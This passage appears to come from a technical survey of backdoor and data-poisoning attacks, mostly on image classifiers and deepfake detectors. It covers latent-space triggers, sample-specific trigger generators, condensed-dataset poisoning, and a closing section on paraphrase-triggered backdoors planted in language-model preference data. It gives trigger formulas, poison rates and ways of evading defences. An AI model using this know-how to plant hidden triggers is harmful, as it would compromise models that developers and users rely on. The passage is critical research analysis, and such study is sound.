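If the search returned the shift (3, 4), whose length is 5, then $\alpha = 1.3$ would shorten it to (0.78, 1.04) without changing its direction. Longer shifts make the attack more reliable, but they also make the rough skin texture this trigger produces easier to see.

The custom trigger doesn't need a surrogate. The attacker chooses facial features that are rare in the training data and combines the directions in the latent space that control them:

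$$t = \sum_i \beta_i a_i.$$

Each $a_i$ is a direction of length 1, such as "more smile", and $\beta_i$ sets how far to move along it. Han and colleagues took the directions from InterFaceGAN, an existing method for editing faces. They tested a broad smile alone and a broad smile combined with a younger face.

The trigger should be rare in ordinary training images because they can contradict it. If many fake faces in the training data have broad smiles and the correct label "fake", the victim model can't easily learn that a broad smile means "real". Han and colleagues measured smiles by the mouth's share of the face's area. The share was below 2.5% in most ordinary images and higher in the poisoned ones. Faces that looked younger than 20 were also uncommon in the ordinary images.

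Combining two rare features makes the overlap even smaller. If 5% of ordinary faces had a broad smile, 10% looked very young, and the two features were independent, only 0.5% would have both.

### Results on the detectors

The data consisted of 30,000 photographs and 30,000 generated faces, half from StyleGAN and half from an older GAN. Of these 60,000 images, 48,000 were used for training. The poison rate in the main comparison was 2.78%, but Han and colleagues don't say whether this is a share of the whole set or of the target class. If it is a share of the 48,000 images, about 1,330 faces were poisoned.

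The table also gives the detector's accuracy on generated faces that the attacker made without the trigger, all of which it should call fake.

| Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the attacker's untriggered faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | not given | 99.99% | 99.60% |
| Optimised shift | 97.10% | 99.99% | 99.20% |
| Broad smile | 97.70% | 99.91% | 99.40% |
| Broad smile and youth | 99.30% | 99.84% | 99.70% |
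| White square in the corner (BadNets) | 99.80% | 99.98% | 100.0% |

Han and colleagues summarize their attack's results as an attack success rate (ASR) above 99%, a loss of clean accuracy below 0.2 percentage points and a poison rate below 3%. In this comparison, only the trigger that combines a smile with youth meets all three criteria. The other two have an ASR between 97% and 98%.

At a poison rate of 4.17%, increasing the size of the shift, $\alpha$, from 1.0 to 1.5 raised the ASR of the optimised trigger from 93.0% to 99.5%. At a rate of 2.78%, a modest smile had an ASR of only 86.3%, and making the face look younger as well raised it to 95.1%. Han and colleagues attribute the modest smile's low ASR to the fact that StyleGAN already generates many smiling faces. The attacker therefore has to choose between an ordinary expression, which the victim model learns less reliably, and an unusual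 one, which a person might notice.

Five older attacks that alter pixels directly had an ASR of between 98.4% and 100% on the same task, so the latent triggers did not improve the ASR. Their possible advantages are in how they look and how well they survive defences.

The attack worked on more than one victim architecture. At a poison rate of 4.17%, the three latent triggers had an ASR of 95.9% to 99.0% on the Xception detector and 97.3% to 99.3% on ResNet-34, another standard network. Changing the surrogate also made little difference. The optimised trigger had ASRs of 97.70% and 96.84% with two alternative surrogates.

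The test of transfer from surrogate to victim is less demanding in its data. The surrogate and the victim trained on different images, but the collection that supplied the surrogate's photographs also supplied half of the victim's, and StyleGAN generated all of the surrogate's fakes and half of the victim's. The results therefore don't show how well the optimised trigger would work if the attacker had to guess what kinds of faces the victim's owner had collected.

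### Shifting a text description in Stable Diffusion

Han and colleagues also made poisoned faces with Stable Diffusion. Here they shifted the text embedding, the list of numbers into which a text encoder $E$ converts the written description of the picture, and left the VAE's code alone. They computed the direction for a feature by subtracting the embedding of a neutral description, $p_0$, from that of the same description with the feature added, $p_+$:

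$$a = E(p_+) - E(p_0).$$

They then added a multiple of $a$ to the embedding of an ordinary description. This doesn't require training or a surrogate. The optimised trigger was impractical with Stable Diffusion because finding it would require tracing the effect of $t$ through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory.

Entanglement was a problem here too. When Han and colleagues applied the smile direction at every step, the picture sometimes showed a different person. Applying it only in the later steps reduced this problem. For the trigger with two features, they applied the smile direction and then the age direction, because putting both into one description could cause unwanted changes.

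At a poison rate of 3.99%, the smile had an ASR of 96.53%, and the smile combined with youth had one of 96.62%. Clean accuracy stayed above 99.8%. The second feature barely raised the ASR here, but with StyleGAN it had raised the ASR of a modest smile by nearly nine percentage points.

### A shift in the VAE's code

In InvLBA, their clean-label attack on datasets enlarged with generated images, Xiang and colleagues shift Stable Diffusion's latent image code. They chose latent triggers because pixel triggers worked poorly on generated images. COMBAT, an earlier clean-label attack that trains a network to produce its trigger, had a mean attack success rate of 22.70% on six ordinary datasets. When Xiang and colleagues added generated images to the training data and put the trigger on some of them, the mean fell to 7.86%. They explain this partly with a theorem.

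To make a poisoned image, the attacker starts with a real picture from the target class. The VAE's encoder turns it into a code $z_0$, and the attacker adds a known amount of noise:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\, \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The number $a_t$ sets how much of the original code remains at noise level $t$. The attacker then applies the trigger, which consists of a list of multipliers $w$ and a list of additions $b$:

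$$z_t' = (1 + w) \odot z_t + b.$$

In these formulas, $t$ marks the noise level and $w$ is part of the trigger, whereas in the attack by Han and colleagues $t$ was the shift and $w$ was the code. Every poisoned image uses the same $w$ and $b$, but the shift, $w \odot z_t + b$, still varies somewhat between images because the multipliers in $w$ have a larger effect on larger numbers in $z_t$.

A limit $\rho$ then keeps each number in $z_t'$ within $\rho$ of its old value. Suppose a code had only two numbers, $z_t = (0.4, -1.2)$, and the trigger were $w = (0.1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 0.3)$. The multiplier turns 0.4 into 0.44, and the addition turns −1.2 into −0.9. With a limit of 0.2, the change of 0.04 is allowed, but the change of 0.3 is reduced to 0.2, so the result is (0.44, −1.0).

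The diffusion model then removes the remaining noise, and the VAE's decoder turns the code into a picture. Xiang and colleagues apply the trigger partway through denoising, after the picture's rough layout has formed. The later denoising steps help hide the change.

### How InvLBA finds its trigger

Xiang and colleagues choose $w$ and $b$ with a surrogate model whose weights stay fixed. They adjust the two lists until the surrogate assigns altered pictures from every class to the target class. As in the work of Han and colleagues, tracing an adjustment through the full denoising process is impractical, so they estimate the finished code in one step:

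$$z_{0 \mid t} = \frac{z_t' - \sqrt{1 - a_t}\, \psi(z_t', t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}.$$

Here $\psi$ is the diffusion model's prediction of the noise. This formula reverses the earlier one that added the noise. For example, if $a_t$ is 0.64, the original number is 2 and the noise is 0.5, the noisy number is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.9$. If the model predicts the noise correctly, the estimate is $(1.9 - 0.3)/0.8 = 2$, the original number, but if it predicts 0.7 instead, the estimate is 1.85. One step therefore gives a rougher picture than the full process, but it lets the attacker calculate how each part of the trigger affects the surrogate's answer.

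Xiang and colleagues apply the limit $\rho$ only when they generate the poisoned images, not during this search, so the trigger in the training data may be weaker than the one they optimised.

### Success across six small datasets

Three of the six datasets are small versions of larger collections, with 100 images per class: CIFAR-10-S, ImageNet-10-S (everyday objects and animals) and CelebA-S (faces). The other three are Caltech-101 (objects), Cars and Pets. Xiang and colleagues generated four new images for every original.

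The poison rate was 20% of the target class, counting both original and generated images. In CIFAR-10-S, the generated images increase each of the ten classes from 100 images to 500, so the poisoned portion is 100 images, or 2% of the 5,000 in the whole set.

The algorithm Xiang and colleagues give would produce slightly fewer poisoned images. It poisons each generated image of the target class with a probability of 20%, which comes to about 80 images, or 1.6% of the whole set.

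The table gives the 20% rate as an approximate share of each whole training set, assuming classes of equal size. The last column gives the best result among six earlier attacks, with or without generated images in the training data.

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned share of whole set | ASR of InvLBA | Best ASR of earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S | 10 | 2.0% | 98.27% | 12.51% |
| CelebA-S | 8 | 2.5% | 97.56% | 75.20% |
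| ImageNet-10-S | 10 | 2.0% | 72.44% | 40.89% |
| Pets | 37 | 0.5% | 69.12% | 32.44% |
| Caltech-101 | 102 | 0.2% | 53.15% | 19.53% |
| Cars | 196 | 0.1% | 39.91% | 21.36% |

The mean ASR was 71.74%. Narcissus, the strongest earlier attack on average, had a mean of 25.31%.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the low ASR for Cars to its 196 classes. The results broadly fit that explanation, since the ASR tends to fall as the number of classes rises. The number of poisoned images can't be the whole reason, because the attacker had more of them for Cars (about 42 originals per class) than for Caltech-101 (30) and still did worse.

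The earlier attacks scored low partly because of the test conditions. Xiang and colleagues tuned every attack to be invisible, which weakens those that rely on a conspicuous patch. The datasets were also very small. Without generated images, an attacker who poisons 20% of a class in CIFAR-10-S has only 20 poisoned images. Under these conditions, the attack of Turner and colleagues had a mean ASR of 2.43%, although it often succeeded on the full CIFAR-10 with hundreds of poisoned images.

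Clean accuracy changed by no more than 1.46 percentage points on any dataset. Xiang and colleagues report only these changes, not the accuracy itself. Classifiers trained on 100 original pictures per class may be weak, which could have made the trigger more effective.

### Transfer to other architectures

In the main experiments, the surrogate and the victim model had the same architecture. Xiang and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 surrogate to attack victims with three other architectures on the three smaller datasets. Two of these, MobileNetV2 and VGG13, are convolutional networks like ResNet-18, and the third, ViT-Small-8, is a transformer.

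| Dataset | ResNet-18 (same as surrogate) | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | ViT-Small-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S | 98.27% | 74.09% | 76.44% | 84.91% |
| ImageNet-10-S | 72.44% | 70.33% | 84.22% | 50.00% |
| CelebA-S | 97.56% | 76.33% | 91.11% | 98.19% |

The ASR averaged about 78% over the nine new combinations, compared with 89% when the architectures matched. The attack was usually weaker on the new architecture but never failed, and in two cases it did better. The attacker still had a major advantage, because this method optimises the trigger on the victim's own original images. That is realistic if the attacker is the one enlarging the dataset, but much less so if the attacker only publishes generated pictures online.

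### Whether the victim learns the shift or the generator's traces

Generated images often contain faint regularities that a classifier can detect even when a person can't. Every poisoned image in these experiments came from a generator, so a victim model could in principle learn to associate these regularities, rather than the latent shift, with the target label. The attack success rate (ASR) would still be high, because the triggered test images come from the same generator.

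When Han and colleagues added only the poisoned faces to the training data, the victim model tended to classify the attacker's untriggered faces as real too, even though the data already included about 12,000 StyleGAN faces correctly labeled "fake". The attacker's faces may have differed from those in some incidental way, such as how they were cropped.

Han and colleagues generated a second set of faces from the same codes without the shift, labelled them "fake", and added them to the training data. Both sets came from the same generator and differed only in the shift, so the victim model had to use the shift to tell them apart.

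With the trigger that combines a smile with youth, the victim model classified 993 of 1,000 triggered faces as real, but only 3 of 1,000 untriggered ones. An unpoisoned detector classified 4 of 1,000 untriggered faces as real. Han and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a model's output. In their examples, it highlighted the mouth for the custom triggers and the whole face for the optimised one.

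This control rules out traces that both sets of faces share, but the shift may create others. Han and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion sometimes draws abnormal teeth, and a broad smile exposes the teeth. A victim model could have learned to detect badly drawn teeth instead of broad smiles. Testing it on smiling faces from a different generator would help to tell these apart, but Han and colleagues used the same generator for the triggered test faces and the poisoned faces.

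InvLBA's setting has a similar safeguard. Every class contains four generated images for each original, and the generated images outside the target class are all clean. Traces of Stable Diffusion therefore appear in every class, so they can't by themselves identify the target.

Only the poisoned images go through an extra step, so that step itself may be acting as the trigger. Xiang and colleagues did not report a test of this. They could have sent test images through the same process with $w$ and $b$ set to zero and checked whether the victim model assigned many of them to the target class.

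### Whether the shift would fool a clean model

Both the optimised trigger and InvLBA use a shift that already changes a surrogate model's outputs. If the shift has the same effect on a victim model trained on clean data, the attack is an ordinary adversarial attack that exploits weaknesses every such model has. Poisoning the data would be unnecessary, and removing a backdoor from the victim model would not stop the attack.

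This is a realistic possibility for detectors of forged faces. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes a single change to StyleGAN's latent input that made an unpoisoned detector classify fake faces as real. The altered faces were nearly indistinguishable from the originals. *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold* (2021), which shares two authors with the paper by Han and colleagues, describes adjusting StyleGAN's inputs separately for each face until the detector classified it as real.

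Such a shift may work by removing the traces on which the detector relies. *Counterfactual Explanations for Face Forgery Detection via Adversarial Removal of Artifacts* (2024) uses optimised changes to latent codes to remove such traces. If the optimised trigger of Han and colleagues also removes them, any detector, poisoned or not, would be less likely to classify faces carrying the trigger as fake.

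Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) on a clean model would directly test whether the shift alone fools the detector. Han and colleagues don't report this number in their main comparison. Their plots of ASR against poison rate start at a poison rate of zero, meaning an unpoisoned detector, but the text doesn't state the ASR at that point. The plots' ASR axis runs from 0% to 100%, with an enlarged view of the range above 85%, which suggests that the curves start well below that range. They also report that the ASR rises with the poison rate. If the shift alone had fooled the detector, adding more poison would have made little difference.

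The custom smile triggers provide better evidence because they weren't optimised to fool a detector. They still did as well as the optimised trigger or better, so adversarial weakness is unlikely to explain their results. The poisoned data probably account for much of the optimised trigger's effect, but the published numbers don't show how much.

The question is more open for InvLBA. Xiang and colleagues used a surrogate with the victim's architecture to train a trigger that pushes images from every class toward the target, and they did not report the ASR on a clean model. In two of the nine transfer tests, the ASR was higher on the new architecture. This is slight evidence against the adversarial explanation, since adversarial changes tend to weaken when the architecture changes.

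Another of their measurements bears on the question indirectly. They applied the trigger to images that belonged to the target class and found that a clean model's average confidence in that class was 0.38 on ImageNet-10-S and 0.23 on Pets. If the shift pushed a clean model strongly toward the target class, its confidence should have been close to 1. The victim's ASR on ImageNet-10-S was 72%, and a clean model with such low confidence on images from the target class is unlikely to assign that large a share of images from other classes to it.

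These low scores are also puzzling because the search for $w$ and $b$ rewards high confidence in the target class. The limit on the shift may have removed most of that effect, or the trigger may have worked on the surrogate but not on the clean model that Xiang and colleagues measured.

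## Experiments with networks that write a different trigger into each input

A shift in the latent code changes each picture differently, but the shift itself stays almost the same. Other attackers train a network to produce a new pattern for each input, mainly because many defences search for a single pattern that works on every image. Researchers developed the main designs in 2020 and 2021, and newer attacks build on them.

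### Patches made from random codes

In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), Salem, Wen and colleagues built a small network that turns a list of random numbers into a square patch. The attacker trains this network together with the victim model. At each step, the attacker generates new patches, pastes them into training images at one of a few allowed positions, and computes two losses. The clean loss measures the victim model's errors on ordinary images, and the backdoor loss measures how far its outputs on patched images are from the target label. The victim model is adjusted to lower both losses, and the patch network to lower only the backdoor loss. Both networks are therefore trained toward the same backdoor goal, unlike a GAN's generator and discriminator, which are trained against each other.

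The patch doesn't depend on the picture. One picture can carry many different patches, and any patch should work on any picture. In a second version, the network also takes the target label as input, so the attacker can choose which wrong answer a patch produces.

The attack success rate was about 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the CelebA faces. But it was also 100% when Salem and colleagues used no network and filled the patches with random pixel values. The network's advantage is that the attacker can add terms to its loss, such as one that favors patches that evade a particular detector.

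Random codes don't guarantee varied triggers. On MNIST, the network produced nearly identical patches because its loss didn't reward differences between them. Salem and colleagues fixed this by adding a layer that randomly switches off some of the network's outputs. The patches then looked clearly different, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

The amount of variation the victim model could learn was also limited. The attack worked when the patch had 4, 8 or 16 allowed positions, but both the ASR and clean accuracy fell substantially when it could appear anywhere.

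The attacker doesn't have to control the victim model's training. Salem and colleagues trained the patch network on CIFAR-10, then used its patches to poison MNIST, and the ASR was again 100%. This required poisoning about 10% of the whole training set, compared with 30% when the two networks trained together. A likely reason for the lower rate is that the patches no longer changed while the victim model was learning them.

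### A trigger that works on only one image

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, made the trigger depend on the picture. Their generator $g$ is an encoder-decoder that takes an image $x$ and returns a pattern $g(x)$. A second network produces a mask $m$, which determines where the pattern covers the picture:

$$B(x, g(x)) = x \odot (1 - m) + g(x) \odot m.$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the picture, and where it is 0, the picture stays as it was.

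The attacker wants this pattern to fail on every other picture. During training, each image $x$ with true label $y$ is therefore paired with a random second image $x'$, and chance decides which of three losses applies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cla}} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}\left(f(B(x, g(x))),\, c\right) & \text{with probability } \rho_b \\ \mathcal{L}\left(f(B(x, g(x'))),\, y\right) & \text{with probability } \rho_c \\ \mathcal{L}\left(f(x),\, y\right) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

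In the top line, the image contains the trigger generated for it, and the victim model $f$ must output the target class $c$. In the middle line, the image contains the trigger generated for another image $x'$, and $f$ must output the true label. The bottom line is ordinary training. Nguyen and Tran set both probabilities to 0.1.

A further term, the diversity loss, keeps the patterns apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|g(x) - g(x')\|}.$$

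If two images are 10 apart and their patterns are 5 apart, the diversity loss is 2. If the patterns are 0.1 apart, the loss is 100. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cla}} + \lambda_{\text{div}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$, where $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ sets the weight of the diversity term.

Nguyen and Tran removed these terms one at a time on CIFAR-10. Without the middle line of the classification loss, a trigger made for one image also worked on others. Accuracy on images carrying another image's trigger was about 10%, which is what a model scores if it labels images from all ten classes as the target class.

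Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The classification loss then required the model to give two different labels to the same patched image, so training failed and all accuracies stayed at 10%. With both terms removed, the attack became an ordinary fixed-trigger attack like *BadNets*.

With both terms in place, mismatched triggers still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 94.65% on clean images to 88.16%. Accuracy with mismatched triggers was 95.25% on MNIST and 96.80% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

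This attack needs full control of training. Each time an image comes up, it receives a trigger with probability $\rho_b = 0.1$. Training took about 600 passes through the data, so almost every image, not just 10% of them, carried a trigger at some point. Nguyen and Tran describe their patterns as unnatural and name realism as a goal for later work.

### A hidden message as the trigger

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for the attacker to control training. It uses a network from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking files. An encoder takes a picture and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a nearly identical picture with the string hidden in it. A decoder tries to read the string back.

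The encoder and decoder train together on a loss with four terms. Three terms keep the new picture close to the original, and the fourth penalizes errors in the string the decoder recovers. The attack itself doesn't use the decoder, which is there only to make the encoder write the string into the picture in a form that can be recovered.

The attacker hides the same string in a share of the training images, changes their labels to the target class and hands over the data. The encoder hides the string in faint noise that it adapts to each image. The attack success rate was above 95% on both datasets even when only 2% of all training images were poisoned.

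Nguyen and Tran required each trigger to fail on other images, but the triggers of Li and colleagues often work on them. When Li and colleagues added the noise made for one image to another, the attack success rate was 23.3% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 98.1% on MS-Celeb-1M, a set of faces. They suggest that triggers carry over between faces because faces have similar features.

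The victim models also responded to triggers in images unlike any they had trained on. The ASR was at least 99.9% on photographs from another collection and on images of random noise. The models therefore don't need to match the trigger to the picture's content. They may have learned to detect the string, or just the traces the encoder leaves on every image it processes. Hiding a different string in the test images would help to distinguish these explanations.

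### One trigger disguised as noise

*Invisible Poison* (Ning, Li and colleagues, also 2021) uses an autoencoder too, but only to convert a single trigger image into something that looks like noise. The attacker blends this same noise-like trigger into every poisoned picture, and the autoencoder never processes the pictures themselves.

The autoencoder $A$ learns to preserve what a classifier detects in an image while changing how the image looks to a person. Its loss compares the two versions inside the early layers $\phi$ of an existing image classifier:

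$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\left|\mu\, \phi(A(x)) - \phi(x)\right|_1\right], \qquad \mu = 0.35.$$

Because $\mu$ shrinks the response to the noise version, the loss reaches zero only if that response is almost three times as strong as the response to the original ($1/0.35 \approx 2.9$).

In this clean-label attack, the attacker mixes the noise in equal parts with pictures from the target class, without changing their labels. Turner and colleagues had found that a clean-label attack works better when the picture is harder to recognise. This attack may benefit both from the equal mixing, which halves the contrast of the original picture, and from the autoencoder, which amplifies the trigger.

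Ning and colleagues calculate the poison rate as a share of the whole training set. Their ImageNet10 data have ten classes of 500 images, so a rate of 10% means poisoning the entire target class. At 1%, or 50 images, the attack success rate was 97.2%.

They compared this with the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, which reached 42.0% at the same rate. The comparison favours the noise trigger because it covered the whole 224-by-224-pixel picture, while the patch measured 44 by 44. In Ning and colleagues' tests with photographed images, their own attack had an ASR of 95.8% with a full-size trigger but only 20.6% when the poisoning and activation triggers were both 44 by 44.

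The noise trigger had an ASR below 9% when a camera photographed the triggered picture from a screen. The 95.8% came from a second, visible trigger. Ning and colleagues trained another network to make this trigger, which still works on the victim model after printing and photography degrade it.

### Making triggered images look clean inside the model

Even when a trigger is invisible, the triggered images can form a separate group in the victim model's feature space, which lets a defender find them. Doan and colleagues trained the generator and the victim model together to prevent this separation.

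The trigger is a small amount of noise that depends on the image:

$$T(x) = x + g(x), \qquad \|g(x)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The limit applies to every colour value, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 in the experiments. If the values run from 0 to 1, this is about 2.5 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

The victim model $f$, with weights $\theta$, minimises

$$\sum_i \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\right) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(T(x_i)), \eta(y_i)\right).$$

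The $\alpha$ term rewards correct answers on clean images. The $\beta$ term rewards the attacker's answer, $\eta(y_i)$, on triggered ones. At the same time, the generator minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(T(x_i)), \eta(y_i)\right) + R(F_c, F_b).$$

The sum makes the trigger effective. The term $R$ measures the distance between $F_c$, the features of the clean images, and $F_b$, the features of the triggered ones. It is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least average distance that one set of points must move to match another.

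This distance is hard to compute for features with hundreds of dimensions but easy on a line. Suppose three clean images have the values 1, 2 and 4, and three triggered images have 5, 2 and 3. Sorting the triggered values gives 2, 3 and 5, each of which is 1 away from its partner, so the distance is 1. Earlier methods projected the clouds onto thousands of random lines and averaged the results. Doan and colleagues use one line per class, taken from the weights $w_c$ that the model uses to score that class:

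$$R(F_c, F_b) \approx \left(\frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} W\left(w_c^\top F_c,\; w_c^\top F_b\right)^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, and $W$ is the distance on a line. These directions are informative because the model uses them to tell classes apart.

If the attacker wants every triggered image to go to one class, $R$ can't reach zero, because the model computes its answer from these features. If triggered and clean images had the same overall distribution of features, the model would spread the triggered images over all the classes. Triggered images can still blend in with clean images from the target class, and a defender would check whether they do.

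Doan and colleagues plotted both kinds of image within a single predicted class. Without $R$ they formed separate clusters, and with $R$ they mixed. On CIFAR-10, the separation score was 0.979 for *BadNets* and 0.038 for the new attack, where 1 means perfect separation and about 0 means none.

Training the generator and the victim model together to the end gave poor clean accuracy on all but the simplest dataset. Doan and colleagues therefore trained them together for 50 passes, froze the generator, and trained the victim model alone for another 450. The attack success rate was 99% on all four datasets, slightly below the 100% of LIRA, an earlier attack by the same group.

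### Traces left by a denoising autoencoder

A denoising autoencoder learns to restore damaged pictures. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, used one to make a visible mark faint. The attacker finds the edges in a picture, colours them dark red, and passes the result through the autoencoder, which removes most of the red. The remaining red is the trigger, and it varies from picture to picture because the edges do.

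The autoencoder trains on pairs of marked and original pictures, and its output should be as close as possible to the original. With $I(x)$ for the marked picture and $A$ for the autoencoder, this amounts to minimising

$$\|A(I(x)) - x\|^2.$$

The printed formula compares $I(x)$ with $x$ and leaves out the autoencoder, which must be a slip, since that quantity doesn't change during training.

Like Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues change only the data and the labels. With the edge pattern and 1% of the whole set poisoned, the ASR was 94.63% on 200 ImageNet classes and 99.53% on MS-Celeb-1M. With 10% poisoned, it was at least 99.8% on both. The autoencoder took less than three minutes to train, and one trained on faces worked just as well for poisoning ImageNet.

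The triggers also failed on other images, even though nothing in the training required this. With mismatched triggers, the ASR was never above 1.52%.

This doesn't show that the victim model learned the edges. Wang and colleagues also tried coloured corner points and a blend of random noise, and on ImageNet all three marks gave an ASR between 99.83% and 99.87%. All three use the autoencoder, so, as with InvLBA, the extra processing step may itself be the trigger, for instance through a slight blur.

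Blur would also explain why a trigger made for one picture fails on another. The trigger is presumably the difference between the rebuilt and original versions of a picture, and adding that difference to a second picture doesn't blur the second picture. Wang and colleagues (2023) did not report how the victim model classifies unmarked photographs rebuilt by the autoencoder. If the model assigned many of them to the target class, any picture rebuilt by the same autoencoder could activate the backdoor by accident.

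The journal version (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025, in *IsBad*) reports the same top attack success rate of 99.8% and adds tests against two more defences.

### Poisoning a condensed dataset

Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one, so that a model trained on the small set performs almost as well. One common method adjusts the synthetic images until their average features match those of the real images. A company might share a condensed set to save bandwidth or protect privacy. *SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that plants a backdoor while condensing the data. The company has the original images but doesn't control how the recipient trains a model.

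The attacker first condenses the clean data and trains a surrogate model on the result. The two classes that the surrogate most often confuses become the source and the target. The attacker then trains a generator to add a small change to each source image so that the surrogate assigns it to the target class.

The attacker relabels the altered source images as the target class, adds them to the real target images, and condenses that class again. The recipient gets only the resulting synthetic images, which contain some of the altered images' features.

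Yang and colleagues tested five datasets and four condensation methods, with 50 synthetic images per class. The ASR was between 97.3% and 100%. The generator trains only on the source class, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those of attacks that move every class to the target. The attacker also starts with the pair of classes that models confuse most easily. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may be weaker when the attacker needs a particular pair, such as a stop sign and a speed-limit sign, and that it works best with a relatively high poison rate.

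They also derived a limit on how unusual the poisoned target class can look. On average, its features lie no farther from those of clean target images than

$$\rho\,(\gamma\varepsilon + \delta).$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of altered images in the mixture, and $\gamma\varepsilon$ is the farthest the trigger can move an image's features. The gap between the classes, $\delta$, is the greatest distance from any source image's features to the nearest clean target features. The clean images add nothing to the average, and each altered image adds at most $\delta + \gamma\varepsilon$. If $\rho = 0.2$, $\gamma\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, the limit is 0.22, and a completely invisible trigger would lower it only to 0.20. In a case like this, choosing two similar classes can lower the limit more than making the trigger fainter.

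In CIFAR-10 tests that removed parts of the method, replacing the generator with a fixed pattern barely lowered the ASR, from 98.90% to 98.76%. The generator mainly made the triggered images look more like the originals. Using an arbitrary pair of classes raised the ASR slightly, to 99.46%, but reduced clean accuracy from 62.6% to 59.1%. Yang and colleagues say the ASR fell slightly in this test, which doesn't match their own numbers.

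The attack is less reliable when the recipient's model has a different architecture from the one used for condensation. Yang and colleagues tested 36 such combinations. With DC, an older condensation method, the ASR was below 90% in eight of nine cases, including one where it was zero. They attribute this to the poor quality of DC's data, which also gives low clean accuracy.

Quality can't be the whole explanation, because another method, IDM, had the best clean accuracy of the four on CIFAR-10 for all three new architectures (64.5% to 68.9%) but an ASR of only 53.9% to 76.6%. The generator also learns to fool a surrogate directly, so the ASR on a clean model would show, as with InvLBA, how much of the effect comes from poisoning.

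### How the image attacks compare

The table gives one representative result for each attack, with two for Salem and colleagues. Figures in brackets are the accuracy of a model without the backdoor, where the paper reports it.

| Attack | Dataset | ASR | Clean accuracy | Poison rate | Does the attacker control training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues, joint training | MNIST | about 100% | 99% (99%) | 30% of whole set | Yes |
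| Salem and colleagues, ready-made patches | MNIST | 100% | about 99% (99%) | about 10% of whole set | No |
| Nguyen and Tran | CIFAR-10 | 99.32% | 94.65% | 10% of images in each pass, plus 10% with mismatched triggers | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet, 200 classes | 99.5% | 85.5% (85.8%) | 10% of whole set | No |
| Ning and colleagues | ImageNet10 | 97.2% | 98.2% (98.3%) | 1% of whole set, 10% of target class | No |
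| Doan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 94% | Every image used with and without the trigger | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, edges | ImageNet, 200 classes | 99.83% | 85.78% (86.26%) | 10% of whole set | No |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, condensed | 98.9% | 62.6% | "Relatively high" share, measured against target class | No, but controls condensation |

The ASR is close to 100% in almost every experiment, so it is of little use for judging which design is best. Fixed patches did just as well in several of these papers. For instance, *BadNets* had an ASR of 99.7% on ImageNet in the tests by Li and colleagues.

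In the 200-class datasets, even a 1% poison rate triples the size of the target class. Both training sets contain 100,000 images, or about 500 per class. Poisoning 10% of the whole set adds about 10,000 false images to the target class, 20 times the number of genuine ones. An owner who counted the images in each class would notice, unless the attacker supplied most of the dataset or the classes were already very uneven.

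### Triggers written in text

Changes are harder to hide in text than in an image, because a reader can notice a single odd word. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to paraphrase prompts so that the wording itself acts as the trigger. The attack targets a language model in the last stage of training, when it learns which of two responses people prefer. The attacker paraphrases some prompts and swaps which response is marked as preferred, teaching the model to give harmful responses to prompts worded that way.

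The paraphrasing model gets feedback from two other language models, called discriminators, which classify prompts as paraphrased or ordinary. Its score is higher when the paraphrase keeps the original meaning, when the stronger discriminator can detect it, and when the weaker one can't. If the stronger discriminator can detect the paraphrase, that suggests the victim model will be able to learn the trigger, and the weaker one's failure suggests that the trigger isn't too obvious.

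With only one discriminator, the paraphrasing model tended to insert the same phrase into every prompt. Nguyen and Tran saw the same problem with image triggers when they removed their diversity loss. In both cases, a fixed pattern is the easiest solution unless the training penalises it.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning 3% of the training data, about 2,250 of 75,077 examples, was enough for an effective backdoor. The attack succeeded about as often as one triggered by a fixed sentence, and it transferred to victim models from other developers. Prompts that an ordinary paraphraser had reworded in an informal style did not reliably create a backdoor at this poisoning rate.

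Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same paraphrasing model to generate 100 versions of the trigger for each of 512 test prompts. On average, 40% to 60% of these versions worked, compared with 10% to 20% of those from the ordinary paraphraser.

There is no target class here, so a response counts as a success if it is harmful enough according to a separate model trained on clean data to score responses. These success rates therefore don't measure the same thing as the ASR of an image attack. The victim models were fairly small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

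The attack is most vulnerable to latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's internal representations while training it to behave well anyway. This greatly reduced the effect of both the paraphrased and the fixed triggers, although Pathmanathan and colleagues warn that it can make a model less capable.

### What a VAE would change

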